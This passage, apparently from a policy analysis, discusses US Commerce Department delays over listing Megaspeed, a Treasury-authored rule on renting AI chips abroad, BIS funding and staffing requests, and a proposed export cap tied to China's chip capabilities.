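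Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, so ignorance does not explain its delay. Lobbying by Nvidia is also a weak explanation, because the company stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and had little business left to protect. Commerce had a respectable procedural reason to wait, because publicity might have harmed the Justice Department's criminal case. But diplomacy fits the wider pattern best. Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, three weeks before the truce with China, and cited a Reuters report that it had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. Trump, who had suggested a diplomatic motive, told reporters, "I understand both sides of it," according to the Associated Press.

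Three days after Bessent's interview, BIS released its rule on renting chips abroad and attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies normally present a rule as their own, even when others helped draft it. After a public accusation of delay, it seems more likely that officials wanted companies, and perhaps Beijing, to know whose idea the rule was, though Commerce may have wanted to give credit. The text is too detailed to have been drafted in three days, so the work must have begun before the scandal.

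The text seems to be the work of people familiar with export controls. It uses the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) measure of performance and accounts for the possibility that companies might split their computing across linked sites. BIS also lists Patrick McCartney, who heads its AI and computers division, as the technical contact. The text probably either had input from BIS specialists or borrowed from earlier BIS drafts.

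It does have flaws that more involvement from BIS might have prevented. It leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together, which an experienced licensing officer would probably have noticed. It also omits memory speed, which BIS had included in its January rule after the trouble with the H20. This omission may have been deliberate, because a single number is easier for data centres to apply.

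The rule has not settled the dispute over who is in charge. It gives Commerce Secretary Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*). The Commerce Department, which Treasury Secretary Bessent accused of acting too slowly, will therefore decide how strictly to apply the rule that the Treasury wrote.

### What would better rules cost?

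The administration's main remedy is more money for BIS. It has asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, up from $235 million in 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Congress may not provide all of it. For 2026, a House committee offered the full $303 million that BIS requested, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but the final figure was $235 million.

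Most of the increase would pay for enforcement. BIS wants $151.9 million for 290 agents and about 40 more officers abroad, and $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts. Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of the agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures partly support this, since penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than BIS's whole budget. But one company, Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total, and cases that large don't occur every year. Fines should also eventually fall if enforcement deters violations.

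The request would do little for the people who write rules and judge applications. *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, notes that BIS's statement doesn't mention expanding licensing or guidance, and that the new engineers would serve partly as expert witnesses. BIS budgets $308,000 for each of these positions, so another 50 technical staff for licensing would cost about $15 million a year at the same rate. Hiring them would be harder than paying for them, because most federal salaries stop below $200,000 and a good chip designer can earn several times that at Nvidia.

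Some improvements at BIS would cost almost nothing. GAO recommended that BIS make a long-term staffing plan, give other departments access to its files and consult those departments before it changes licence conditions. Commerce agreed to all of this. Replacing BIS's old computer systems, some of which date from 2006 according to the Heritage Foundation, would cost more. BIS asked for $3.5 million in 2025 just to start.

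The most ambitious proposal would replace fixed limits with one that rises as China's own chips improve. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) suggested selling China only chips slightly better than the best it can mass-produce, and capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's. Nvidia could then keep some customers who would otherwise buy from Huawei, without giving China a large advance.

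To apply this, officials would first have to decide which Chinese chip is best. Huawei's older Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, while the newer 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000 but faster memory. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,824, 27% above the 910C's and almost twice the 950DT's, so whether Nvidia could sell it would depend on which chip officials chose and how they defined "marginally". BIS would need a permanent staff to test and count Chinese chips, and Huawei could influence the limit by exaggerating its products' performance. Whether the cap allowed any sales would also depend on how officials counted China's computing power. By Epoch AI's October 2026 count, China already has about 14% as much computing power as the United States, so the cap would allow no sales. It would probably allow some if the count excluded smuggled chips.

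If the truce with China was the reason for waiting, more engineers and better limits would not have put Megaspeed on the Entity List any sooner. BIS could be required to tell Congress in confidence how each department votes on such cases and how long Commerce takes to publish the result. This would cost very little and make it harder for a president to quietly hold back a listing during trade talks.
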